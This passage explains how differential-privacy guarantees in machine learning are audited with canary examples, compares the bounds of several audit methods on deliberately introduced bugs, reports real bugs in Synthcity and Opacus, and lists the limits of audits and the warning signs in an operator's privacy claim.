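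In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) get a tighter bound by keeping each canary's full score instead of reducing it to a guess of "in" or "out". They trained an image classifier with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 8 and 5,000 canary examples, and gave the auditor the noisy result of every training step. They then deliberately introduced three mistakes. An audit detects a mistake if its lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is above 8.

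| Software | True $\varepsilon$ | 2023 method | 2025 method | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clip norm | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the sampling rate used in the calculation | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

Only the new method caught all three, and the 2023 method caught none. The new method can still miss small mistakes. Its bound is a little over 80% of the true value in the first row, so a bug that raised $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 9.5 would probably pass. The test used ordinary central training that protects single examples, but Agrawal and colleagues show that their method also works with the correlated noise of DP-FTRL.

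Adding more canaries does not always help, because they can interfere with each other and become harder to detect. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) design canaries that avoid this, using as little as a hundredth of the computation that earlier design methods needed.

Real software has similar bugs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reports an audit of widely used open-source libraries, which found two bugs in the Synthcity library's version of PrivBayes, an algorithm for producing synthetic data. Another bug had the opposite effect, in a program that adds up privacy losses. The program used $1/\delta$ where the correct formula has $\ln(1/\delta)$. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$ that replaces 23 with ten billion, so the reported loss would be far too high. This didn't harm anyone's privacy, but the gap between the measured and reported losses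 exposed the mistake. The auditors stopped at the first bug they found in each program, so there may be more.

Reading the code can also reveal problems. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) examines Opacus, Meta's library for private training, from version 0.9.0 to 1.5.4. Recent versions divide the noisy sum by $\lfloor Nq \rfloor$, the number of records times the sampling rate, rounded down. That divisor can still depend on whether Ana takes part. With $q = 0.01$ and 50,000 records including hers, it is 500, and without hers it is 499. The paper shows that this can weaken the guarantee.

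### What an audit cannot see

An audit of the models can't show Ana what happens to her update before the server adds noise. A server that copies every raw update and then adds the right noise produces the same models as an honest one, so the canary tests give the same results. Detecting the copying would require inspecting the server itself, and preventing it requires something like secure aggregation or a TEE.

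Audits can also miss faults that the attack isn't designed to exploit. If the server used a guessable seed for its noise, an audit based on cosines would find nothing unusual, because the noise would still look random. An audit of one run also doesn't cover the next. An operator that audits itself could use the correct software for the test and a different version afterwards.

Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend audits as a supplement to DP. The calculation gives an upper limit on the privacy loss if the software is correct, and the audit gives a lower limit for the software that ran. If the audit's figure is higher than the calculated one, and chance can't explain the difference, there is a mistake somewhere. If it is lower, there may be no mistake, or the audit's attack may have been too weak to find one.

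### Warning signs in a privacy claim

- The operator gives an $\varepsilon$ but no $\delta$, or doesn't say whether it covers an example, a device or a person.
- The figure covers one day or one upload, and nothing limits the total.
- The only evidence is that the data stays on the phone, or that known attacks failed.
- The calculation assumes random sampling, but the phones decide when to connect.
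- The software sets the clip norm or the divisor from private data without adding noise.
- The published $\varepsilon$ is the lower bound from an audit.
- The operator calls the system private without saying who can read the updates before the noise is added.
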